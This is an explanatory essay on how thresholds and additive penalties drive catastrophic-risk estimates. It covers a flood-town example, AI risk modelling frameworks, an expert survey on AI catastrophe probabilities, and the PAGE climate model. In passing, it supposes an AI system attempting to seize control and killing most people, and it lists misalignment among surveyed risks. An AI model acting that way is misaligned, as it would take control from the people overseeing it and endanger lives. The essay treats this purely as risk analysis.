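# How thresholds and additive penalties drive the results of catastrophic-risk models

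## What is a catastrophic-risk model, and where do cut-offs and added penalties enter it?

A catastrophic-risk model uses assumptions about hazards to calculate the probability or expected amount of very large harm. Insurers run such models for earthquakes and hurricanes, engineers for nuclear reactors, and economists for climate change. In the last few years, a small number of researchers have begun to build them for advanced AI. The output is usually one figure or a range, such as the yearly chance of a meltdown or an expected loss in euros. To produce it, the modeller estimates quantities such as how likely an attack is and how many people it would kill. The modeller also decides where ordinary harm ends and catastrophe begins, at what point damage turns from gradual to abrupt, and which items to add together. These decisions can change the result more than any of the estimates, though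 most debate is about the estimates.

### Scenarios, probabilities and harms

Engineers usually start from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 definition of a risk as a scenario (what can happen), its likelihood and its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI and splits modelling into two stages. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation then assigns them a likelihood and a severity.

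The scenarios then have to become one result. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) gives the standard engineering recipe: multiply the consequence of each accident sequence by its probability, and combine the products across all sequences. With *n* scenarios, where scenario *i* has probability $p_i$ and harm $c_i$, the sum is the *expected harm*:

$$E = p_1c_1 + p_2c_2 + \dots + p_nc_n$$

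The *probability of exceeding a given harm* *T* is the sum of the probabilities of all scenarios whose harm is at least *T*, assuming that no two of them happen together. The size of a scenario's harm affects this sum only by determining whether the scenario is included.

*Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) has a pair of risks that shows how far the two measures can part. One is a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.1, the other a loss of 200 with probability 0.5. Suppose that otherwise nothing is lost. Expected harm is 100 in both cases. The chance of losing at least 150 is 10% for the first and 50% for the second; the chance of losing at least 500 is 10% for the first and zero for the second. So an analyst who ranks by expected harm gets a tie, and one who ranks by exceedance can get either order, depending on *T*. (Expected harm is the area under the curve that plots the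 chance of exceedance against *T*. An exceedance probability is one point on that curve.)

Both calculations require expressing harm as a number, which also involves a choice. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) observes that most risk research treats this step as natural and does not justify it. The paper also holds that the choice of numbers does not affect a measure's use in decisions as long as worse scenarios get worse values. That is right for ranking single scenarios, but taken literally it fails once the numbers are multiplied by probabilities. If the loss of 200 is scored as 2 and the loss of 1,000 as 5, the worse loss still has the higher score. But the two risks no longer tie, because the first comes to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the second to 0.5 × 2 = 1.

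### Where the lines and the plus signs sit

Take a town on a river, with invented figures for the highest water in a year:

| Highest water | Chance per year | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 metres | 10% | €2 million |
| 5 metres | 2% | €10 million |
| 6 metres | 0.2% | €40 million |

Expected damage is €0.48 million a year.

The *outcome threshold* is the amount of harm above which an event counts as a catastrophe. If the town council sets it at €5 million, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2.2%. At €20 million, the chance is 0.2%, though the river and the houses are the same. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from law. California's Senate Bill 53, which covers developers of the most advanced AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars of damage.

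A *trigger threshold* is the value of a model variable at which the model switches to a worse branch. The town has a levee 5.5 metres high, and the analyst assumes that it holds until water runs over the top. If the levee fails, the town loses its waterworks, which the analyst counts as a flat €100 million loss. This is an *additive penalty*, a fixed amount added to a loss or score when a condition holds, whatever the values of the other terms. Only the 6-metre flood overtops the levee, so the penalty raises expected damage by 0.2% of €100 million, to €0.68 million. But levees sometimes give way before the water reaches the top. If this one fails at 4.5 metres, the 5-metre flood also triggers the penalty, and expected damage is €2.68 million, nearly four times as much.

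Nobody in the town has ever seen 6 metres of water, so the 0.2% comes from a curve that a hydrologist fitted to past floods and extended upwards. She used only floods above 3 metres, because ordinary high water may follow a different pattern from rare floods. This 3-metre mark is the *tail threshold*, the event size above which data are used to fit the distribution of extreme events. A higher threshold would leave her fewer floods to work with, while a lower one would include floods that may distort the fit. Researchers who study nuclear accidents face the same choice. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) divides incidents between 1957 and 2011 into five periods of 25 events and refits the tail of each at a series of thresholds. The chance of a loss above *x* falls off roughly as $x^{-\mu}$, and the estimates of μ cluster around 0.7 once the threshold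 is above 30 million dollars.

The *decision threshold* is the level of risk or capability at which a rule requires action. Suppose the regional government pays for a higher levee wherever the yearly chance of a catastrophe is above 1%. If an event counts as a catastrophe at €20 million and the levee is assumed to hold to 5.5 metres, the chance is 0.2% and the town gets nothing. If an event counts at €5 million instead, or the levee is assumed to fail at 4.5 metres (which makes the 5-metre flood a €110 million event), the chance is 2.2% and the region builds the higher levee, even though there are no new observations of the river.

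Like the flat €100 million, *severity scores* can bring addition into a model. A severity score is a number, such as 1 to 5, that stands for a band of harm rather than an amount. The town's emergency planner might give a flood 4 for damage to houses, 2 for health and 3 for transport, for a total of 9. A heatwave with scores of 1, 5 and 3 gets the same total. Governments use bands too. Touzet and colleagues point to the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats from pandemics to cyber attacks on a grid of likelihood and impact categories. Bands make sense where past data are scarce or absent. For such cases, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimates in coarse steps, such as orders of magnitude, over precise probabilities that nobody can support. But bands also introduce new cut-offs at their edges. If one band runs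 from €1 million to €10 million and the next from €10 million to €100 million, losses of €9 million and €11 million fall in different bands, while losses of €11 million and €95 million fall in the same one.

Modellers also add up *pathways*, the separate ways a harm can happen. Water can enter the town over the levee (0.2% a year), up through the drains (1%) or from a failed dam upstream (0.1%), so the planner reports a total of 1.3%. This total is right if no two of these happen in the same year, but if the same storms overtop the levee and back up the drains, the planner has counted some years twice. The total also leaves out any pathway nobody thought of, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

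### Why the stated uncertainty leaves them out

*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the value of a number in a model. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the model's form, such as whether its terms are added or multiplied.

Analysts routinely handle the first kind by giving each doubtful number a range, having a computer draw values from the ranges thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation), and reporting how far the results spread. Suppose that every euro figure in the river model, including the waterworks, could be wrong by up to 20% in the same direction. Expected damage then lies between €0.54 million and €0.82 million, and the town reports that range. If the levee fails at 4.5 metres, however, expected damage is €2.68 million, more than three times the upper end.

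The choice to add a penalty is even harder to capture in such a range, because no change to the numbers in an additive model makes it multiplicative. A colleague might argue that a broken levee multiplies damage, say by 3.5, instead of adding a fixed sum. Both versions give €140 million for the 6-metre flood, and both give €0.68 million a year if the levee holds to 5.5 metres. If it breaches at 4.5 metres, the additive version gives €2.68 million a year and the multiplicative version gives €1.18 million.

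An analyst could give a cut-off a range instead of a single value. This makes sense for the levee, because it breaks at some water height that engineers could try to find. The other three cut-offs are choices. The council defines how much damage makes a flood a catastrophe, so there is no true value to measure. The tail threshold is a compromise between having enough data and having the right data, and the decision threshold reflects how much risk people will accept. A simulation draws from beliefs about unknown facts, and the analyst has no such beliefs about these three. They therefore tend to stay in the model as constants, and the published range holds only for the values that somebody picked.

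The nuclear paper also uses the results of a safety analysis to fit a model of how accidents cascade. It reports a 95% interval of 0.90 to 0.91 for the probability that an accident propagates. This very narrow interval assumes a minimum size of 10⁷ and doesn't show how the estimate would change with a different minimum.

When a harm is frequent, experience corrects a poor choice of cut-off or penalty. If two models put the yearly chance of a flood at 10% and 2% because they use different cut-offs, the first predicts about ten floods in a century and the second about two, and the town's records will show which is closer. For a rare event, the same fivefold disagreement might be between one chance in 1,000 a year and one in 5,000. The chance of a century without the event is then about 90% under the first model and 98% under the second, so a hundred years without one would hardly change the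 odds between them.

AI has no long historical record to check a model against, not even an uneventful one. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, as Jackson and colleagues note, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and the near misses that might stand in for them are little documented. Waiting until there is enough evidence to check an AI risk model would defeat its purpose.

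### The state of practice for AI

Jackson and colleagues based their account of the field on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and on their own later analysis. It covers only catastrophic misuse, mainly for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and parts of the risk of losing control of AI systems. They say that five research traditions contribute to AI risk models, and that most of these introduce their own cut-offs or sums.

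Probabilistic risk assessment comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted "top event" that the analyst fixes in advance, such as core damage, and works back to its causes through AND and OR gates. At the OR gates, analysts commonly add the probabilities of separate routes. An event tree starts from a first failure and follows what happens as each safeguard succeeds or fails. Cybersecurity contributes methods that estimate losses from the frequency of attacks, the vulnerability of targets and the size of the damage, along with a widely used severity score for software flaws. Bayesian statistics contributes networks that represent how the probability of one step depends on another. Research on intolerable risks and "red lines" supplies decision thresholds, which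 in AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly levels of capability described in words. The last tradition, analysis of catastrophic AI risk, has produced detailed scenarios but few ways of assigning probabilities to them.

The paper compares two proposals for putting these pieces together, but the comparison is not independent, because its authors include people who worked on each proposal. Murray and colleagues build scenarios step by step, ask experts for the probabilities, and report results such as a range for expected damage per year; a companion paper applies the method to cyber attacks. The other proposal, on which Jackson herself was lead author, uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a risk threshold that would call for a response. The first method leads towards expected harm and the second towards exceedance. These two measures can rank the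 same risks differently, as the losses of 1,000 and 200 showed.

Before modellers estimate any parameter, they choose which variables to include, how those variables depend on each other, and how to compute the total. Jackson and colleagues call these choices the model's "architecture". They are hard to revisit, and the field has no consensus on which formalism suits which risk. Dependence is hard to model because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten, so most current models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If an attack needs two steps that each have a 10% chance of success, its overall chance is 1% if the steps are independent, but 10% if a single underlying skill settles both.

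Regulation has not settled what form a risk model should take. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. Signatories commit to using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate may be qualitative, and they may express it as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. All three examples in the Code sort risks into categories or bands. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. These tiers are decision thresholds, which the companies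 must set and justify themselves.

The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", but names no method. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), The Future Society's summary of a memo written with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, lists the questions this leaves open: what makes a practice state of the art, who has to take part in determining it, and how to settle competing claims. Jackson and colleagues also report that there is no consensus.

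They describe an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field should expect to need several models rather than a single unified one. One approach they favour is to keep models with slightly different structures and compare the results, because differences in the results help to locate the structural assumptions that matter most. They also count it as a good sign when two models disagree widely about expected damage but rank the same countermeasures in the same order. That agreement is useful to a government that has to choose between countermeasures. But a rule that requires action above a fixed level of risk depends on the estimated level itself, and two models that agree only on the ranking can still put the risk on opposite sides of the threshold.

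## How much does the estimate depend on what counts as a catastrophe?

The river town's council can cut its estimated yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2.2% to 0.2% by raising its outcome threshold fourfold, from €5 million to €20 million. The definitions in use for AI differ by much more, with the highest requiring about 16 million times as many deaths as the lowest.

### Where people draw the line

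California's Senate Bill 53 sets the lowest threshold, at 50 deaths, and by most accounts serious injuries count toward it too. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, uses the same figures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, reportedly reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

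Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The top level of their scale started at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion. They compare their results with a Metaculus forecasting question whose title sets the threshold at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. They also mention the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise reported in 2023, in which an event had to kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, to count as a catastrophe.

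| Definition | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York | over 50 (or serious injuries) | over $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| OpenAI | thousands (or grave injuries) | hundreds of billions | very roughly $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | over 1 million | over $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Persuasion Tournament | about 800 million | no figure | – |

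The deaths column rises steadily, but the money column doesn't. A cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody is a catastrophe on the survey's scale but falls below the Metaculus threshold. An attack that kills 10,000 people and does $5 billion of damage meets the Metaculus and OpenAI thresholds but is only "severe" on the survey's scale. The definitions therefore have no single order from lenient to strict, and anyone who converts one into another has to say whether they mean deaths or financial damage.

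The last column shows dollars per death. At California's rate of $20 million per death, the survey's $100 billion would correspond to 5,000 deaths, but the survey's scale pairs it with 1 million, 200 times as many.

### What the survey asked and found

In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue and include toxic content, fraud, weapons, job losses and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varies from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

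For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The points an expert gave to "catastrophic" are that expert's percentage probability of a catastrophe from that risk, and the published figure is the average over the experts who rated it.

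Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. No risk fell below 5% in either scenario. (The 24 include harm to AI systems themselves. The scale had no column for that, and the authors warn against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.)

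The authors point out that the experts behind these averages specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey.

The average can also be well above what most of the panel believes. The paper reports that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that 80 out of 100 experts give a risk 5% and the other 20 give it 40%. The average is 12%, so the risk would be counted with the 18 above the 10% cut-off, even though 80 of the experts put it at half that level.

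### Counting again at other percentages

The finding "18 of 24" depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe and on the 10% cut-off for putting a risk on the list. The 10% cut-off is easier to vary because doing so doesn't require collecting new answers.

| Probability of catastrophe | Risks, business as usual | Risks, pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% or more | 24 | 24 |
| 10% or more | 18 | 5 |
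| 15% or more | at least 5 | 0 |
| 20% or more | at least 2 | 0 |

The "at least" entries count only risks whose probabilities appear in the paper's main text. Dangerous capabilities is above 20%, and so is weapons and cyberattacks. Three more risks are above 15%, namely power centralization, competitive dynamics (an AI race that leads developers to release unsafe systems), and misalignment. Mitigations lower the probability of misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it must start at about 17%. Environmental harm would be a sixth risk above 15% if the 17% reported by PPC Land, a trade publication, is right.

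The right-hand column is very sensitive to the cut-off. All five risks that stay above 10% with mitigations are at 11% or 12%, so a cut-off of 13% would leave none and a cut-off of 5% would include all 24. Mitigations reduce the number of risks above 10% from 18 to five, but the averages give little support to the conclusion that they remove most of the danger, or to the conclusion that five risks resist them. Dangerous capabilities is one of the five, and its probability drops by about 10 points, as much as that of any risk the authors single out.

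For the five risks with the highest average severity score, Saeri and colleagues give intervals in the main text:

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

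Of the five intervals, only the one for false information contains 10%, whereas three contain 15% and four contain 20%. A 10% cut-off therefore happens to be fairly safe for these five risks. It is probably less safe for the other 13 of the 18, because any risk averaging under 14% could fall on either side of the cut-off if its interval, like the one for false information, extends about four points below its average.

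The authors computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average varies. The intervals reflect chance variation in who was on the panel, but they would be just as narrow if every expert had misunderstood the scale in the same way.

In a footnote, the authors call 10% "a descriptive reference level for comparing twenty-four distributions, not an objective threshold", and add that small changes to the scale could push individual risks across it. This caution is largely missing elsewhere, including in the paper's own conclusion, which calls 10% unacceptable under most frameworks for governing risk. A heading in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". A press release from the University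 of Queensland (2026) gives at least 10% as the probability of catastrophic outcomes "from AI", although the survey asked about each risk separately and produced no figure for AI as a whole.

### What the experts had to picture

The scale describes each of its five levels for ten types of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. When a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were to use the highest level reached on any of them, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland. A risk therefore produces a catastrophe if any of the ten harms reaches the top level.

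This makes the probability at least as high as that of the likeliest single harm, and every column added to the scale can only raise it. Suppose each of the ten has a 2% chance of reaching the top level. If they always arrive together, the chance of a catastrophe is 2%. If they are independent, it is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

If the ten harms are independent, a probability of about 1% for each is enough to bring a risk to 10%. Real harms would lie somewhere between these extremes. The survey did not ask for the ten probabilities separately.

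The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities therefore includes catastrophes that don't kill a million people. This probably matters most for risks that seem unlikely to kill that many by 2030. The survey defines environmental harm as the energy use of data centres and the materials and emissions that go into AI hardware. An expert who gave it a high probability may well have been thinking of $100 billion in damage or of the environmental column. Similarly, an expert who gave a high probability to inequality and unemployment may well have been thinking of financial damage or harm to democratic norms. Both risks are among the five that stay above 10% with mitigations.

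It would matter less which column an expert had in mind if the top levels of all ten were about equally bad, but the authors doubt that they are. They suggest that "authoritarian lock-in", which counts as catastrophic under democratic norms, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. By contrast, the top level of the financial column, "economic collapse to global economic collapse", starts too low, at $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. In the infrastructure column, the example for continental or global collapse is "multiple countries without power", which would include a blackout of a few hours in two small neighbouring countries.

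The scale also has a gap between its top two levels. In the financial column, "minor" covers $10,000 to $1 million, "substantial" $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion, but a pilot with six experts showed that this was too low, because estimates of some current harms already exceed $10 billion a year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, in line with other research on global catastrophes, but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore has no level, and the property damage column has the same gap. The team acknowledges this and says that a sixth level would have burdened the experts too much for too little gain in precision.

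Suppose an expert thinks a risk has a 15% chance of costing around $50 billion and a 5% chance of costing more than $100 billion. With the same beliefs, she reports a 5% chance of catastrophe if she rounds the $50 billion loss down to "severe" and a 20% chance if she rounds it up to "catastrophic".

Some of the experts' written comments suggest that it is also unclear which losses to add together before comparing the total with the scale. One expert thought it would be hard for modest safeguards to keep the cost of discriminatory AI under $20 billion a year. A loss of that size falls in the hole if counted for one year, but over the five years of the survey it comes to $100 billion, which is the threshold for a catastrophe. Another, whom PPC Land quotes, observed that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the loss would already exceed the $1 million at which "substantial"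 harm begins, even if everyone else were better off. A third asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. The council rarely has to think about this, because a flood has a date and a place. Many of the harms in the survey build up from small losses spread over millions of people, so whether they amount to a catastrophe depends on the period and population counted.

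The estimate also can't be calculated from these levels for other definitions in use. California's threshold of 50 deaths falls within "substantial" (1 to 99 deaths), while its billion-dollar threshold falls within "severe". Adding the points for "severe" and "catastrophic" would miss an incident with 60 deaths, but adding "substantial" as well would include an incident with one death. The project's chart in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* uses a lower threshold, with the probability of substantial harm or worse on the vertical axis. The page's invented example is a risk with 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic, which gives 50% at the chart's threshold and 5% at the threshold used for the headline finding.

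### Moving the line along a power law

To work out how much a different line would change a probability, an analyst needs an assumption about how quickly larger harms become rarer. A common one for disasters is a power law, the form that described the costs of nuclear incidents earlier. If *X* is the harm and *u* the outcome threshold, then

$$P(X > u) = C\,u^{-a}$$

for all *u* above some minimum, where *C* is a constant and *a* sets how fast the tail thins out. Dividing the probability at a new line *v* by the probability at the old line *u* removes the constant:

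$$\frac{P(X > v)}{P(X > u)} = \left(\frac{u}{v}\right)^{a}$$

How much the estimate changes depends only on the ratio of the two thresholds and the exponent *a*. Harms ten times as large are ten times as rare if *a* = 1, but only about three times as rare if *a* = 0.5.

Suppose a panel puts the chance of more than a million deaths at 20%, and the power law holds above that threshold. The exponent of 0.7 is roughly the one for nuclear losses. It is included only as a middle case, since nothing suggests that deaths from AI would follow it.

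| More than | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million deaths | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million | 6.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 million | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 800 million | 0.7% | 0.19% | 0.025% |

With the same beliefs, switching from the survey's threshold for a catastrophe to the tournament's lowers the estimate from 20% to 0.7% in the first column and from 20% to 0.025% in the last.

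Much smaller changes to the threshold would be enough to change the survey's main finding. The probability for false information falls from 12.8% to 10% if the $100 billion threshold rises to $128 billion with *a* = 1, or to $164 billion with *a* = 0.5. With *a* = 0.5, raising the threshold fivefold, to 5 million deaths or $500 billion, divides every probability by 2.24. Dangerous capabilities, the highest of the 24 risks, then falls to 9.6%, so no risk reaches 10%. Lowering the threshold to a fifth of its original value moves every risk that was above 5% to above 11%. The number of risks at 10% or more therefore goes from all 24 to none over a 25-fold range of thresholds. That range is narrower than the mismatch between the survey's own thresholds for deaths and for money, if California's rate is a fair way to compare them.

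This calculation assumes that probability falls with severity at the same rate for all ten types of harm, which has no clear meaning for democratic norms or privacy. It also assumes that each expert's answers follow a smooth curve relating probability to severity. But experts may respond more to the word "catastrophic" than to the number beside it, and one who gives 20% for a million deaths might give nearly the same for five million. In that case, changing the threshold would hardly change the reported probabilities, but they would also be weak evidence of how likely any particular number of deaths is.

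The formula fails if the threshold is low enough. If the probability is 20% at a million deaths and *a* = 1, it reaches 100% at 200,000 deaths. With *a* = 0.5, it reaches 100% at 40,000. The curve has to flatten somewhere above those points, unless the panel thinks a disaster of that size is certain within five years. A power law therefore cannot be used to extend an estimate from the survey's threshold down to the 50 deaths in California's law.

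### Comparing the survey with the tournament

Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament's forecasts for its much higher threshold ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, and they attribute the difference from their own results to their more lenient definition. Under the power law, this could be right. A panel that said 20% at a million deaths would agree with 0.35% at 800 million if *a* were about 0.6, and with 0.01% if *a* were about 1.1. Neither exponent is outlandish, so the two groups may have had the same view of the future, and the gap of between 57-fold and 2,000-fold may come entirely from the definition.

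But the agreement is no evidence that this is what happened. Whenever the higher threshold has the lower probability, some positive exponent will connect the two figures exactly, so the formula was bound to fit. The two exercises also differ in many other ways. The survey asked people who work on AI risk, while the tournament also included forecasters, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. If the survey's panel gave probabilities ten times as high as the tournament's forecasters would have given at the same threshold, exponents between about 0.26 and 0.8 would account for the remaining difference. The tournament's own figures differ by a factor of 35 at a single threshold.

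The tournament's report also appeared more than two years before the survey's experts gave their answers, and AI systems improved a great deal in between. The tournament counted only deaths, while an expert's answer of 20% in the survey might come mostly from scenarios involving financial losses. If the same expert put the chance of a million deaths at 1%, the tournament's figure should be compared with that 1%, and the exponents above would no longer apply.

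The definition of a catastrophe includes a time period as well as a number of deaths. The tournament's forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. That is well above their highest estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2030, even though extinction is the larger harm.

A power law may also be wrong for some of the risks, because it assumes that harms come in every size, each somewhat rarer than the one below. An AI system that tried to take control might fail and kill few people, or succeed and kill nearly everyone, with few outcomes in between. Suppose 3 of the 17 percentage points for misalignment represent takeovers that kill nearly everyone. Raising the threshold from one million deaths to 800 million would then leave the probability at 3% or more, whereas a power law with *a* = 1 would reduce it to 0.02%. The threshold matters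 far more for fraud or cybercrime, where losses do come in all sizes.

The authors propose a separate Delphi study to reach consensus on the levels of harm. This would help with the mismatched columns and the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. It would not show how much the probabilities depend on the threshold, because every expert would still be using the same one. To measure that, the organisers could divide a panel at random and give each group a different death threshold, or ask every expert for the probability of more than 1,000, a million and 100 million deaths from the same risk. The answers would show how steep the experts believe the tail to be, without anyone having to assume an exponent.

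## What happens when a model adds a fixed loss once a threshold is crossed?

Expected damage in the river town nearly quadrupled when the flat €100 million loss applied from a lower water level. The same thing happens in a model with one hazard and one threshold, where it is easy to calculate. Let *X* be the size of the hazard in a given year. Each unit of *X* does ordinary harm *c*, and if *X* exceeds a trigger threshold *T*, the model adds a penalty *K*:

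$$L = \begin{cases} cX & \text{if } X \le T \\ cX + K & \text{if } X > T \end{cases}$$

The penalty equals *K* with probability $P(X > T)$ and zero otherwise, so expected harm is

$$E[L] = c\,E[X] + K\,P(X > T)$$

Suppose *X* has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance that it exceeds any value *x* is $e^{-x}$. With *c* = 1 and *K* = 100, expected harm is 5.98 if *T* = 3, 2.83 if *T* = 4 and 1.67 if *T* = 5. Ordinary harm contributes 1 to each figure, and the penalty contributes the rest.

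The slopes of this formula give the effect of a small change in either choice:

$$\frac{\partial E[L]}{\partial K} = P(X > T), \qquad \frac{\partial E[L]}{\partial T} = -K f(T)$$

Here $f(T)$ is the probability density of *X* at the threshold, roughly the chance that the hazard lands within a narrow band around *T*, divided by the width of the band. The slope in *K* is at most 1, but the slope in *T* has no upper limit because it is proportional to the penalty. A larger penalty therefore makes expected harm more sensitive to the position of the threshold. Starting from *T* = 4, a 10% increase in *c* raises expected harm by 3.5% and a 10% increase in *K* raises it by 6.5%, but a 10% increase in *T* lowers it by 21%.

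A small increase in the hazard always adds ordinary harm at the rate *c*, and it sometimes pushes *X* over the threshold, which adds harm at the rate $K f(T)$. At *T* = 4, the total is 2.83 per unit of increase, compared with 1 without the penalty. Nearly two thirds of the added harm therefore comes from the few years in which *X* was already just below 4.

### Two policies that change places

A government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A halves *c*, the ordinary harm per unit. Policy B leaves ordinary harm unchanged but cuts the probability of crossing the threshold by a quarter.

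| *T* | Chance of crossing | Expected harm, no policy | With A | With B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.98% | 5.98 | 5.48 | 4.73 |
| 4 | 1.83% | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.51 |

Policy A always saves 0.5, while policy B saves a quarter of $100e^{-T}$, where *T* is the threshold and $e^{-T}$ is the chance of crossing it. The two policies save the same amount when that chance is 2%, at *T* = ln 50, or about 3.91. B is better below this threshold and A is better above it. An analyst who sets the threshold at 3.8 and one who sets it at 4 will therefore recommend different policies, even if they agree about everything else in the model.

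If *T* is 3, a government that chooses A instead of B is worse off by 0.75 a year, whereas if *T* is 5, choosing B instead of A leaves it worse off by only 0.33. A government that cannot find out where the threshold lies therefore has some reason to lean towards B.

The tie also depends on how quickly large hazards become rare. The exponential distribution has a thin tail. If the chance of exceeding *x* is instead $1/(1+x)^2$, the mean is still 1 but very large hazards are more common. Expected harm is then 7.25, 5.00 and 3.78 at the same three thresholds, and B is better at all of them. The policies tie only at *T* = 6.07.

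None of this matters to an official who ranks policies by the chance of losing more than 100 in a year. B ranks higher wherever the threshold is, because almost every loss that large includes the penalty and A does nothing to prevent losses from crossing the threshold.

### The PAGE climate model

PAGE is a model of the economic damage from climate change, developed by Chris Hope at the University of Cambridge. The Stern Review, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change, used a version called PAGE2002. In this version, a "large-scale discontinuity", such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, becomes possible once warming passes a threshold.

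As Hope (2006), in *The Marginal Impact of CO2 from PAGE2002*, sets out, the chance of a discontinuity rises in a straight line once warming *W* passes the threshold *T*. If *p* is the added chance per degree and *k* the share of GDP (a region's yearly output) that a discontinuity would destroy, the model adds this to its other damages:

$$\max(0,\; W - T) \times p \times k \times \text{GDP}$$

With PAGE2002's most likely values for Europe, the threshold is 5 °C of warming, each further degree raises the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points, and the loss is 10% of GDP. Six degrees of warming therefore adds an expected loss of 1% of GDP, and seven degrees adds 2%. Because the model multiplies the loss by its chance, damage rises more steeply above the threshold but doesn't jump when warming crosses it.

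Hope gave each of the three numbers a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and had the computer draw from these ranges. Hope (2011), in *The Social Cost of CO2 from the PAGE09 Model*, revised them:

| | PAGE2002 | PAGE09 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold (warming since pre-industrial times) | 2, 5, 8 °C | 2, 3, 4 °C |
| Added chance per further degree | 1, 10, 20 points | 10, 20, 30 points |
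| Loss to the EU | 5, 10, 20% of GDP | 5, 15, 25% of GDP |

At 4 °C of warming, the most likely values in PAGE2002 give no risk of a discontinuity, while the most likely values in PAGE09 give a 20% chance of losing 15% of GDP, which is an expected loss of 3% of GDP once the damage has built up.

Ackerman, Stanton, Hope and a colleague (2009), in *Did the Stern Review underestimate US and global climate damages?*, had already tried the new values for the threshold and the chance of catastrophe in PAGE2002. They argued that most discussion of ice-sheet loss, including the Stern Review's own text, put the danger well below 5 °C of warming. Over 5,000 runs, average catastrophic damage in 2100 rose from 0.3% of world GDP with the Review's values to 2.6% with the new ones.

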